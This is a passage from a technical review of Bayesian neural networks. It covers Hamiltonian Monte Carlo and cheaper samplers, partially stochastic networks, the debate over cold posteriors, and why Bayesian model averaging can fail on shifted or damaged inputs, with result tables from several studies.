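where g is the gradient of the log posterior, estimated from a small batch of data, z is a fresh standard normal draw for every weight, and ε is the step size. With exact gradients and a vanishing step size, the weights would follow the posterior. In practice the steps are finite and the batch adds noise of its own, so the samples come from a somewhat different distribution. A variant called SGHMC adds momentum, and another repeatedly raises and lowers the step size so that the sampler can leave one region and settle in another.

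Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes both errors at a much higher cost. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is −log p(D|w) − log p(w):

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, using the gradient over the entire training set at each one.
3. Compare the total energy (height plus kinetic energy) at the end with the energy at the start. An exact simulation would conserve it.
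4. Accept the new position with probability e^(−increase in energy), or with certainty if the energy fell. Otherwise stay at the old position.

Momentum makes HMC efficient. In the standard normal example, two independent draws are about 4,472 apart. A random walk with steps of length 1 needs about 20 million steps to cover that distance, while a particle moving steadily in one direction needs about 4,472. The accept-or-reject step corrects the simulation's errors, but these errors grow with the number of weights, so larger networks need smaller steps to keep HMC from rejecting almost every proposal.

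### The HMC study

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on practical network architectures to find out what the true posterior looks like. Their main network was a 20-layer residual network with roughly 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They also classified IMDB film reviews with a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. In the image network, they replaced ReLUs with a smooth non-linearity so that HMC would accept more proposals. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images, because the likelihood is not clearly defined when it is used.

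They chose the length of each simulated path as if the posterior were a bell curve with standard deviation α in every direction. Each weight would then swing back and forth like a mass on a spring, with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random starting momentum, so the new draw would be independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5, α is 0.447 and a quarter-period is 0.702. The step size was 10^−5, which gives 70,248 steps per draw. Other runs used up to 10^5 steps per draw. In a short test, steps five times as large cut the acceptance rate from 72% to 46%, and steps 50 times as large cut it to 12.5%.

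The computation ran on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and each CIFAR-10 draw took about an hour. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (independent runs from different random starts), discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. In total, this took over 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one SGD network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50. Izmailov and colleagues present HMC as a research tool and call it impractical for ordinary use.

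The table gives the results on the CIFAR-10 test images at T = 1. "Same class" is the share of images for which a method's most probable class matches HMC's. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of class probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
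|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| SGHMC with cyclical step size | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |

HMC also had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. This is the best available evidence that following the posterior closely improves on an equally weighted ensemble, but the improvement is small. The ensemble achieved 81% of HMC's gain in accuracy over a single network with about 1/2,400 of the computation, and the cyclical sampler achieved nearly all of that gain.

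The table supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that deep ensembles come closer to the Bayesian average than standard variational inference does. Izmailov and colleagues also say that the ensemble beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation, but in their own figures it is slightly behind both. The same-class figures partly reflect accuracy, because two methods that are each right about 89% of the time must agree on at least 78% of images. The cyclical sampler's accuracy was almost identical to HMC's, yet it picked a different class for 7% of images. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the posterior.

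### Had the chains converged?

HMC draws from the true posterior only if it runs for long enough, and no test can prove that it has. The usual check compares chains with different starting points using a statistic called R̂, which is roughly the variance of all the draws pooled, divided by the average variance within a chain. R̂ is close to 1 if the chains explore the same region and larger if they are stuck in different regions. With three chains, a value of 1.1 means that the chains' averages differ by about a quarter of the spread within a chain.

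For the predicted class probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were large enough to show that the chains were sampling different distributions. Symmetries can produce this pattern, since two chains may explore different copies of the same functions. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one, so a single chain must already have reached a wide variety of functions. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted a flat slice of weight space through three draws from one chain, the draws appeared to sit on separate peaks. The chain had moved between these peaks, which suggests that high-density routes outside the slice connect them.

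Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published draws and concluded that each chain had missed part of the posterior, and that more chains would probably find further regions. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. On certain corruptions, the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8 percentage points. To see how much of this disagreement could be chance, they simulated chains by resampling the draws of the first chain, and these agreed on more than 94% of images for every dataset.

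The resampling test is somewhat too strict because it treats successive draws as independent, which understates the uncertainty in a slow-moving chain's average. But a slow chain also fails to cover the posterior in the time available, so the practical conclusion is the same. HMC is a good reference for CIFAR-10 test images, where one chain agrees with the other two 94% of the time, but a poorer one for corrupted images, where agreement is 86%. A method that needs less compute and differs from HMC by about as much as the chains differ from each other could be just as close to the exact average.

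### Making only some weights random

Sharma and colleagues argue that if even 512 TPUs are too few to represent the posterior accurately, Bayesian principles give no reason to prefer an inaccurate posterior for all the weights to a posterior for only a few. In a partially stochastic network, one trains most weights in the ordinary way, fixes them, and averages only over the rest.

They prove that such a network can still express any uncertainty about the output. Any random output can be written as a fixed function of the input and some independent noise. If that function is continuous, a wide enough ordinary network can approximate it, so it is enough to feed the network as many random numbers as the output has dimensions. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite dataset will find them. It also adds little for classifiers, since an ordinary network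 can already output any class probabilities.

The experimental case is stronger. Across four approximation methods and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found no consistent benefit from making every weight random.

| Method | Random weights in the partial version | Result compared with the fully random version |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, small regression problem | first hidden layer | similar uncertainty, about 7 times faster |
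| Laplace, CIFAR-10 | input and output layers | slightly better log loss with 900 times fewer random weights |
| SWAG, CIFAR-10 | input layer and first block | better log loss with an eleventh of the memory |
| Variational inference, CIFAR-100 | input layer | 79.5% accuracy against 77.7% |

In the variational inference experiments, an ordinary network with no random weights reached 79.3%, so the fully random network did worse than one that did no averaging. This may be due more to the crude approximation than to the number of random weights. The HMC experiments on small regression datasets are more informative because their sampling was accurate. Predictions improved as more weights became random, then levelled off. When the test data came from a range of inputs missing from the training set, predictions improved at first and then got worse.

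These results weaken the full prescriptive claim that one should average over everything uncertain. They don't establish how to choose the random weights. The best choice differed between approximation methods, so an engineer would have to find it by validation.

### Why extra neurons can make sampling easier

A larger network has more dimensions and more symmetries, so it ought to be harder to sample. Kobialka and colleagues argue that extra neurons also remove some of the obstacles. They use the linear network

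f(x) = Σ w₁ₘw₂ₘx,

where the sum runs over M hidden neurons.

With one neuron and a slope of 1, the settings that fit lie on two separate curves. One contains (1, 1) and the other its mirror image (−1, −1). A sampler moving between them has to pass through settings where a weight is zero, which makes the slope zero and the fit bad.

Adding a second neuron creates a path along which the first neuron's weights can move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Let the first neuron have both weights equal to cos θ and the second have both equal to sin θ, and let θ go from 0° to 180°. The slope is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, because the second neuron supplies the slope when the first passes through zero. The sum of the squared weights, which determines the density of the Gaussian prior, stays at 2. The posterior density is therefore constant along the path, and a sampler can follow it without crossing a region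 of low density.

More neurons also bring the distribution of each weight closer to the prior because, as shown earlier, the covariance between a neuron's two weights shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Plotted against each other, the two weights go from forming a pair of curved ridges to nearly matching the round cloud of the prior. In a ReLU network, a sampler can get stuck if every hidden unit outputs zero, because the gradient then vanishes. More neurons make this less likely. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of M units, the chance for a given positive input is 2^(−M), which is one half with a single unit and about one in a thousand with ten.

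Kobialka and colleagues tested these ideas on small real datasets with far more sampling than earlier work had used, up to 10 million draws from 10,000 chains. In networks with four hidden layers, the weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or one narrow peak. The weights remained strongly correlated, so the posterior had not collapsed to the prior, even where the distributions of individual weights looked unaffected by the data.

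They also measured how predictions improved as they averaged over more chains. For a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the gains levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, which they take as a sign that approximating the posterior is feasible. This result shows that further chains of the same kind add little, but chains that start from similar points could all miss the same region. The theory is also limited because it mostly concerns fully connected ReLU networks and describes the posterior only near the settings that fit best.

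### Samplers that start from trained networks

Recent methods save computation by letting ordinary training find the good regions. Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE), a 2025 method from Sommer and colleagues, trains a deep ensemble and then starts a sampling chain from each member. The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, while the gradient and small random nudges change its direction. An exact simulation would conserve energy, so the sampler sets its step size by how much the energy fluctuates. It omits HMC's accept-or-reject step, which would force it to take very small steps. Each chain spends 50,000 steps on warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 on sampling, from which it keeps 1,000 or 100 draws.

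MILE computes two gradients per step, or 120,000 per chain, compared with about 1.1 million for the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses its own path lengths. On a bicycle-hire dataset with 17,379 examples, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes. Sampling with MILE added 5.4 minutes, and sampling with NUTS added 48.3. MILE also had the best log score (the average log probability of the held-out answers, where higher is better), at 0.645 against 0.625 for NUTS and 0.390 for the ensemble. On the largest network in these tests, which had 106,190 weights, MILE scored only slightly better than the ensemble, at −0.491 against −0.507.

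MILE inherits a weakness of deep ensembles. A chain usually stays near its starting point, and every chain counts equally in the average. Draws within a region may follow the posterior, but the share of draws from each region depends on where training ended, not on the region's posterior probability. The result is close to the Bayesian average only if training reaches regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, and whether SGD does this is disputed.

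MILE also needs the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, developed a version for small batches. They prove that batch noise does no harm in the limit of small steps if it is equally strong in every direction, but biases the samples if it is not. Because the noise is very uneven in real networks, their sampler, pSMILE, rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. It also undoes any step whose energy error is among the largest 2% expected from recent steps, a safeguard without which performance collapsed.

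Rescaling only partly corrects the bias. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, it reduced the squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, while the full-data sampler had a bias of 0.0001. pSMILE still predicted well. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 91.35% accuracy, compared with 89.95% for a deep ensemble and 91.40% for an older cyclical version of SGLD. The experiments ran on two to four graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the hardware used in the HMC study, even though the network was about 40 times larger.

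### How large have the networks become?

In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), two of the developers of these samplers argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as training, once each chain has a good starting point. They collected the following results for large networks. The first two come from pSMILE.

| Network | Weights sampled | Result without sampling | Result with sampling |
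|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | log score −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, photographs in ten classes | 22 million | log score −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | log loss 0.56 (averaged SGD weights) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | detection of unfamiliar inputs 0.80, loss on English 4.20 (SGD) | 0.95 and 4.40 |

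Sampling improved every score except the loss on English text, which got worse. Sampling covered less than 3% of the language model's weights, so the model is a partially stochastic network of the kind Sharma and colleagues recommend. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that most current applications involve only millions of weights, and that only crude approximations are feasible for models with billions. None of these comparisons measures the distance to the true posterior, which nobody has computed for networks of this size.

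The claim of equal compute also covers only the sampling. Every draw is a complete network that must be stored and run. At four bytes per weight, a thousand draws of ResNet-18 take up about 45 gigabytes, and each prediction takes a thousand times as much compute as with one network. Sommer and Rügamer therefore list compressing the draws into something that needs less compute as one of the field's two central problems, alongside exploring the posterior more widely. Kim and colleagues successfully trained one language model to imitate an ensemble, which suggests that such compression can preserve much of the benefit.

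## Why do sharpened posteriors often predict better?

The HMC study sampled from the posterior given by Bayes' rule and found that averaging the sampled networks' predictions beat a single SGD network. A year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) had reported that the Bayesian average predicted worse than SGD, and that making the posterior sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives improved it. Researchers call this improvement the cold posterior effect, because cooling a physical system concentrates it in its states of lowest energy.

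### Two meanings of temperature

One can sharpen a posterior with a temperature T below 1 in two ways. Cooling the whole posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T).

Tempering the likelihood leaves the prior alone:

p_T(w|D) ∝ p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w).

With T = 1/4, both versions treat the data as if every observation had occurred four times. Cooling the whole posterior also divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by four. A simple example is a single weight with a standard normal prior and one observation of it, equal to 2, with noise variance one.

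| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, T = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole posterior cooled, T = 1/4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Likelihood tempered, T = 1/4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Whole posterior cooled, T near 0 | 1 | near 0 |
| Likelihood tempered, T near 0 | 2 | near 0 |

Cooling the whole posterior shrinks its spread without moving its peak, so the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate as T approaches zero. Tempering only the likelihood also shrinks the spread, but it moves the mean towards the parameter setting that fits the data best, and the posterior concentrates there instead. Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior in all their experiments. In variational inference, engineers often reduce the weight on the penalty that keeps the approximation close to the prior, which amounts to tempering the likelihood.

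### The experiment

Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on IMDB film reviews. Every weight had a standard normal prior. They sampled with a stochastic-gradient method with momentum and a cyclical step size, and averaged the predictions of 27 networks for the images and seven for the reviews. On CIFAR-10, the average at T = 1 classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.22% for one network trained by SGD. Accuracy and log loss both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 10^−4, which counts the 50,000 training images as if there were 500 million, the average did better than both the T = 1 average and SGD. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

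Earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing much attention to them. Wenzel and colleagues list four that sampled at temperatures of 1/5 or lower, one because of a programming mistake, and four more that reduced the penalty in variational inference. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at T = 1.

The result counts against the prescriptive claim that predictions should average over the posterior. The expected-loss argument supports averaging only at T = 1. If that average predicts worse than a single network, the prior, the likelihood or the sampling must be wrong. If the sampling is accurate, a better approximation to the posterior is not worth pursuing. The result is less of a problem for the explanatory claim, because Mingard and colleagues' version uses a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for the rest, and raising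 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it.

### Does the likelihood undervalue the labels?

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the usual likelihood does not account for how people build image datasets. Suppose three people label each image independently, and the curators keep only the images on which all three agree. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the chance that all three say "cat" is 0.9³, or 0.73. The chance that all three say "dog" is 0.001, and in the remaining 27% of cases they disagree and the curators discard the image. The likelihood of a curated label is therefore the usual one cubed, which is likelihood tempering with T = 1/3. On this account, the correct posterior is the tempered one rather than the one at T = 1.

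The account also predicts how cold the posterior should be, because T is one divided by the number of labellers. Temperatures of 0.01 to 0.02 would require 50 to 100 people to agree on every example, which is implausible for most datasets. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect. Colder posteriors also do better in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of filtered labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on simplified Atari games, with 50 runs each, and found that performance rose as the temperature fell.

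Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues, including Izmailov and Wilson, made a broader version of the argument in 2022. In a regression model, the noise variance sets how far to trust the observations, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. Almost all the labels in CIFAR-10 are right, yet the posterior still gives substantial weight to networks that are unsure about the training images. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with a likelihood that let them set the expected label noise directly. With the noise set low, the resulting posterior matched or beat a tempered one without any tempering. This is good evidence that the standard likelihood encodes the wrong belief about clean labels, although the new likelihood replaces one adjustable number, the temperature, with another, the noise level.

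### Does data augmentation miscount the data?

Wenzel and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the CIFAR-10 images, but the HMC study did not use this augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results, so they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without augmentation. They also varied the normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using the other images in the batch, so the likelihood of one label depends on those images too. Filter response normalisation uses only the image itself.

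| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | batch | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| yes | filter response | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| no | batch | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| no | filter response | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior improved predictions with data augmentation and worsened them without it, whichever normalisation they used. They conclude that the benefit of cooling is largely an artefact of augmentation. Their intuition is that augmented copies carry extra information, so the posterior should be narrower than one that counts each image once.

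Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the log loss was practically equal. They called the test slightly inconclusive. In both experiments, most of the benefit of cooling disappeared without augmentation, but the results differ on whether any remained.

Removing augmentation to make T = 1 perform well also lowers accuracy. The HMC average reached 89.64% without augmentation, well above SGD without augmentation (83.44%) but below the 92.22% that Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached with augmentation. Part of that gap comes from the HMC study's smaller training set. An engineer who wants accuracy will use augmentation, and then has to decide how to count the augmented copies.

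The usual code for data augmentation averages the log probability of the label over an image's augmented copies. If a network gives the right label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on two copies, this average corresponds to a probability of 0.6, the geometric mean, which is not in general a proper likelihood. One can instead define the network's prediction for an image as the average of the label probabilities over its copies, here 0.65, and use that as the likelihood. Seth Nabarro and colleagues built models of this kind in 2022 and still found a cold posterior effect, so an improper likelihood cannot be the whole reason why the effect appears with augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues' explanation could still apply, since a proper likelihood can also understate how reliable the labels are.

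### Is the prior over weights to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. They drew random networks from it and found that each one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, nor did scaling each layer's variance according to its number of inputs, as engineers do when initialising networks. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units, as would be expected if a bad prior does more harm when there are more weights.

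Wilson and Izmailov reply that such a prior merely has the wrong scale, which a little data corrects. A large variance produces large raw scores, which the last step of a classifier turns into near-certainty about one class. They regard the correlations that the prior creates between images as far more important, because those still affect the posterior when there is a lot of data.

In 2022, Vincent Fortuin and colleagues tried to improve the prior by studying the weights of networks trained with SGD. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large values were more common. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were correlated. Priors with these properties predicted better, and heavy tails weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. In residual networks, however, the better priors slightly strengthened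 the effect. If a poor prior were its main cause, priors that raised accuracy should have weakened it there too.

Several causes may operate at once. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with each of the three factors in its title alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning it fits even the training data too loosely. A likelihood that understates how reliable the labels are would cause underfitting, as would a prior that favours implausible weights.

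### Is the sampling or approximation inexact?

A sampler that wanders too widely would also underfit, and a lower temperature would reduce the wandering, so Wenzel and colleagues ran two checks to rule this out. In an accurate simulation, the momentum of each group of weights follows a known distribution, and 98.9% of their measurements on the image network fell inside the range that should contain 99%. They also generated 100 training examples from a small random network, which made the prior and likelihood correct by construction, so T = 1 had to be best on average. Both their sampler and HMC did best at T = 1. Drawing more samples would not have closed the gap either, since they estimated that infinitely many would lower the log loss on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 only from about 0.36 to 0.34, still worse than the cold average.

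The results on film reviews nevertheless suggest that something in the set-up was at fault. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling helped there even without augmentation. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same kind of network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, though calibration was slightly better at lower temperatures. They point out that Wenzel and colleagues' sampler also did well at T = 1 with large batches, which suggests that noise from small batches had distorted the samples. However, Izmailov and colleagues also used a prior variance at least 40 times smaller, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the sampler and how much from the prior.

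The case against the approximation is much clearer for variational inference. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression, the average variance of its predictions is at least as large as the exact posterior's when test inputs are distributed like the training inputs. This runs against the textbook warning that the method underestimates uncertainty.

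Suppose that each weight has a standard normal prior and that all the training inputs lie along one diagonal line. The data then constrain only the sum of the weights. Suppose they reduce the variance of the prediction for a unit-length input on that line from 1 to 0.01. The exact posterior does this by making the weights negatively correlated, so that their errors cancel. The mean-field approximation cannot represent correlations, so it has to narrow each weight's distribution separately.

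| Number of weights | Exact variance on the line | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.011 |

With 1,000 weights, the approximation's mean is exactly right, but the data have barely reduced its variance. Cooling the whole posterior to temperature T multiplies the variance by T without changing the mean, so a temperature of 0.011 restores the exact predictions on the line. This cold posterior effect arises even though the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no data augmentation. For inputs perpendicular to the line, where the exact variance is still 1, the approximation's variance is already too small, and cooling shrinks it further. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regression on real data, where the best temperature was below 1 for ordinary test points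 and often above 1 for points unlike the training data.

### Prior or method?

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, directly compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. They tested every combination of four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, the last three with heavier tails than a Gaussian) and seven inference methods. The methods were two mean-field variational methods, the Laplace approximation, and four ensembles whose members repel one another in either their weights or their predictions. They trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, cooled the whole posterior to temperatures as low as 10^−7, and repeated each run three times.

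For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors nearly coincided, but the curves differed much more between methods. Cooling helped the variational methods a great deal and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation. It made little difference to ensembles whose members' weights repelled one another, and somewhat more to those whose members' predictions did. The variational methods were the least accurate even at their best temperatures, while the ensembles often matched or beat SGD.

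These results show that a cold posterior effect in a variational network is poor evidence about the exact posterior. They are weaker evidence about priors, because Cheng and colleagues varied the shape of the prior but not its scale, and an approximation that loses most of the information in the posterior may hide differences between priors. Fortuin and colleagues had found that heavy-tailed priors helped when they used a sampler, but made little difference with mean-field inference. The stability of the ensembles is also weak evidence that the posterior at T = 1 is good. Cooling does not move the peaks of a posterior, so networks close to the peaks should hardly respond to it either way.

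### Why wide variational networks ignore the data

The mean-field approximation gets only the variance wrong in linear regression, but in a wide neural network it can get the mean wrong too. Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a class of non-linearities that includes tanh, the mean-field predictions approach those of the prior as the network widens, and so stop depending on the data.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, work out the reason for a linear network with one hidden layer. For a single input x, the network computes f(x) = Σ aₘbₘx, summed over M hidden units, where aₘ has prior variance 1 and bₘ has prior variance 1/M. As Kobialka and colleagues showed for similar networks, the exact posterior represents the slope through tiny correlations between the two weights of each unit, while every weight keeps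 a mean of zero. The mean-field approximation rules out these correlations, so it can represent the slope only by moving the means away from zero.

Variational inference adds a penalty of T × KL(q‖p) to the average loss, where q is the approximation and p the prior, and moving the means increases this penalty. Giving one unit the means a and b adds (a² + Mb²)/2 to the KL term. The smallest increase that gives a slope of β = ab is √M |β|, and spreading the slope over several units does not reduce it. The gain in fit does not grow with M. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise variance one, inputs with a mean square of one, and a best-fitting slope of 1. The gain is then at most 100 |β|. With more than 10,000 units, the penalty at T = 1 exceeds the gain for every nonzero slope, so the best approximation has a mean slope of zero.

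A temperature below 1 reduces the penalty. In this example, the mean starts to respond when T falls below 100/√M, which is 0.1 for a million units. The variance responds only at much lower temperatures, on the order of 1/M. Zhang and Randrianarisoa illustrate this with 40 observations of two inputs. The table gives the values that the prediction at one test point approaches as the network widens.

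| Temperature as the width M grows | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A suitable multiple of 1/√M | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| A suitable multiple of 1/M | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Falls faster than 1/M | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact posterior, T = 1 | 1.03 | 0.25 |

They prove that no temperature of the form τ/M^c recovers both the exact mean and the exact variance, although one temperature recovers the mean and another the variance. At the temperature that gives the right variance, the mean becomes the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. The temperatures of order 1/M that earlier work recommended therefore remove the prior's influence on the mean. The proof covers only linear networks and likelihood tempering, and nobody has done the same analysis for cooling the whole posterior.

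### Is tempering Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering. Every model is wrong in some respect, and they think tempering a posterior is more honest than computing one as if the model were right. They would find it "highly surprising" if T = 1 were the best setting for almost any realistic model, and they cite statisticians who recommend learning T from the data, for example by cross-validation. They respond to the objection that cooling counts the data several times by saying that many Bayesians already use the data twice when they tune a prior by maximising the marginal likelihood. They also find it encouraging that the cold averages beat SGD by a wide margin.

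However, statisticians who distrust a model usually raise the temperature above 1, so that the posterior narrows more slowly and the data cannot make it confident in a wrong answer. Doubt about a model therefore does not by itself favour a cold posterior. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that the theory is easier for T above 1, although they cite work in which lower temperatures help. Justifying T = 0.01 requires a more specific belief, that the model learns too little from each observation. Aitchison gives reasons to believe this when the labels are clean, as do Kapoor and colleagues.

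Wilson and Izmailov also claim that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. This is true for regression with Gaussian noise, where setting T = 1/4 is the same as dividing the noise variance by four. Wenzel and colleagues show that it is false for classification, because the probabilities p^(1/T) no longer sum to one, and rescaling them changes the posterior. Suppose there are two labels, and one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. The ordinary likelihood favours the first network by a factor of 1.5, and tempering with T = 1/4 raises this to 5.1. Rescaling the tempered probabilities to sum to one lowers the factor to 1.2, which is less than without tempering.

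One can repair the argument by assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome. Wenzel and colleagues reject this as "entirely non-Bayesian" because we know the extra outcome never occurs. Aitchison's account answers the objection for curated data, where the extra outcome is that the labellers disagreed and the curators dropped the image. His account does not help when the best temperature is far lower than any plausible number of labellers would imply.

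Critics conclude that a posterior that needs adjusting has lost its justification. If the temperature was chosen only because it scored well on validation data, they are right that the argument from expected loss no longer applies, because the adjusted posterior doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. It can still predict very well, and choosing one number from a short list carries little risk of overfitting. But the evidence for using it is its validation score, as it would be for any other ensemble.

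The criticism is weaker when the problem comes from the approximation. If mean-field inference spreads its predictions too widely, the exact posterior at T = 1 is still justified, and cooling brings the approximation closer to it. Odgers and colleagues therefore recommend different forms of tempering for different causes. They recommend tempering the likelihood when the problem comes from the model or the augmentation, and cooling the whole posterior when the aim is to match the exact predictions, because for Gaussian models this leaves the correct mean unchanged.

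## When does averaging hurt, and can a better prior be built?

Without any cooling, the HMC study's averages beat a single SGD network on ordinary test images but lost that advantage on damaged ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 networks on damaged copies of the test images, like those in the MultiSWAG experiments. The table gives accuracy averaged over all kinds and levels of damage.

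| Method | Ordinary images | Damaged images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.73 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.40 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.50 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 11.05 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 10.52 |
| SGHMC with cyclical step size | 89.63% | 76.43% | 13.20 |

HMC began six points ahead of the single network but ended level with it, and it did worse on the most severe damage. The cyclical sampler, whose predictions were closest to HMC's, lost more than the other approximations in the table.

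This is a problem for the prescriptive claim, because people often recommend averaging precisely for unfamiliar inputs, where hypotheses that agree on the training data can disagree. HMC was, however, better at detecting unfamiliar images than at classifying damaged ones. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one image of a house number, it was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

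### Weights that the data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that have no effect on the training data. The corner pixels in MNIST images are always black, with value zero, so a first-layer weight attached to one of them cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. MAP training instead sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest.

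Suppose ten such weights feed one hidden unit, each has a prior variance of 1, and damage raises their pixels from 0 to 0.5. In a draw from the posterior, these weights add noise with variance 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 (a standard deviation of 1.58) to the unit's input, whereas in the MAP network they add nothing.

This noise has mean zero, so averaging over many draws would cancel it in a linear model, but it does not in a ReLU network. For example, a unit whose input is −1 on the clean image should output zero. With the noise, its input is positive in 26% of draws, and its average output is 0.25.

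The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. Damage that raises one pixel by 0.5 and lowers the other by the same amount then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. MAP training makes the two weights equal, so the changes cancel. In a convolutional network, the pattern has to hold within the small patches that each filter covers. Random noise breaks these patterns, but shifting an image sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged.

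Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the explanation on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled weights almost exactly followed their prior distribution, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the images along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average but not the MAP network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

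| MNIST test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
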